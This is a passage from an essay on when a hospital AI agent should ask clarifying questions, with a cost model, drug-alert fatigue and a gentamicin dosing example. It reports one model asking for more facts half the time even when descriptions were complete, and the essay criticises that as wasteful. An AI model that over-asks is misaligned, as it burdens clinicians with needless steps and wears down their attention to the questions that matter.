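*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three models 200 partial or complete descriptions of patients and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand over to a clinician. The models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200. When the description was complete, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another fact half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models weren't told that the description was complete, so the extra questions weren't absurd, but staff would soon tire of answering them.

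The more serious danger is that people stop reading the agent's questions and approve everything. There seems to be little direct evidence about this, but drug alerts are a close parallel. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts in prescribing systems. The habit forms because clinicians are right to override many of those alerts.

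The simple rule misses this, because it looks at each question separately. Suppose that a pharmacist gives a proper answer 95% of the time when she gets five questions in a shift, but only 50% of the time when she gets 50. Five questions about gentamicin, each worth 150 minutes and costing 3, save

0.95 × 5 × 150 − 5 × 3 ≈ 698 minutes

If the agent adds 45 minor questions worth 4 minutes each, every one of them passes the test of *q* × *L* > *c*. But the total saving falls to

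0.5 × (5 × 150 + 45 × 4) − 50 × 3 = 315 minutes

These numbers are also invented, but the lesson is fairly general. The agent should count the attention a question takes away from more important ones as a reason against asking it.

People may also not know the answer, or not think to give it. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. Although the participants had all the hidden facts in front of them, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same part with a simple prompt left it out only 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a randomised study in which models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but members of the public using the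 same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The study doesn't show how much of that gap came from what people failed to mention.

If the person asked gives a correct and complete answer with probability *r*, and otherwise the agent acts as it would have done anyway, asking saves

*r* × *q* × *L* − *c*

The choice of whom to ask therefore matters. The doctor who ordered the gentamicin for bed 12 is the easiest to ask, but she may be new to the hospital too. If there is a 10% chance that she knows about the six o'clock dose, asking her saves 0.1 × 150 − 3 = 12 minutes on average, which passes the test but leaves nearly all the risk in place. Phoning the pharmacist on call might take 20 minutes and have a 90% chance of working, which saves 0.9 × 150 − 20 = 115 minutes. Handing the whole order back to the doctor would not help much, because she probably doesn't know about the dose. A hospital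 could decide in advance who answers the agent's questions about each kind of order, just as a port doesn't leave a visiting captain to find out who knows the local waters.
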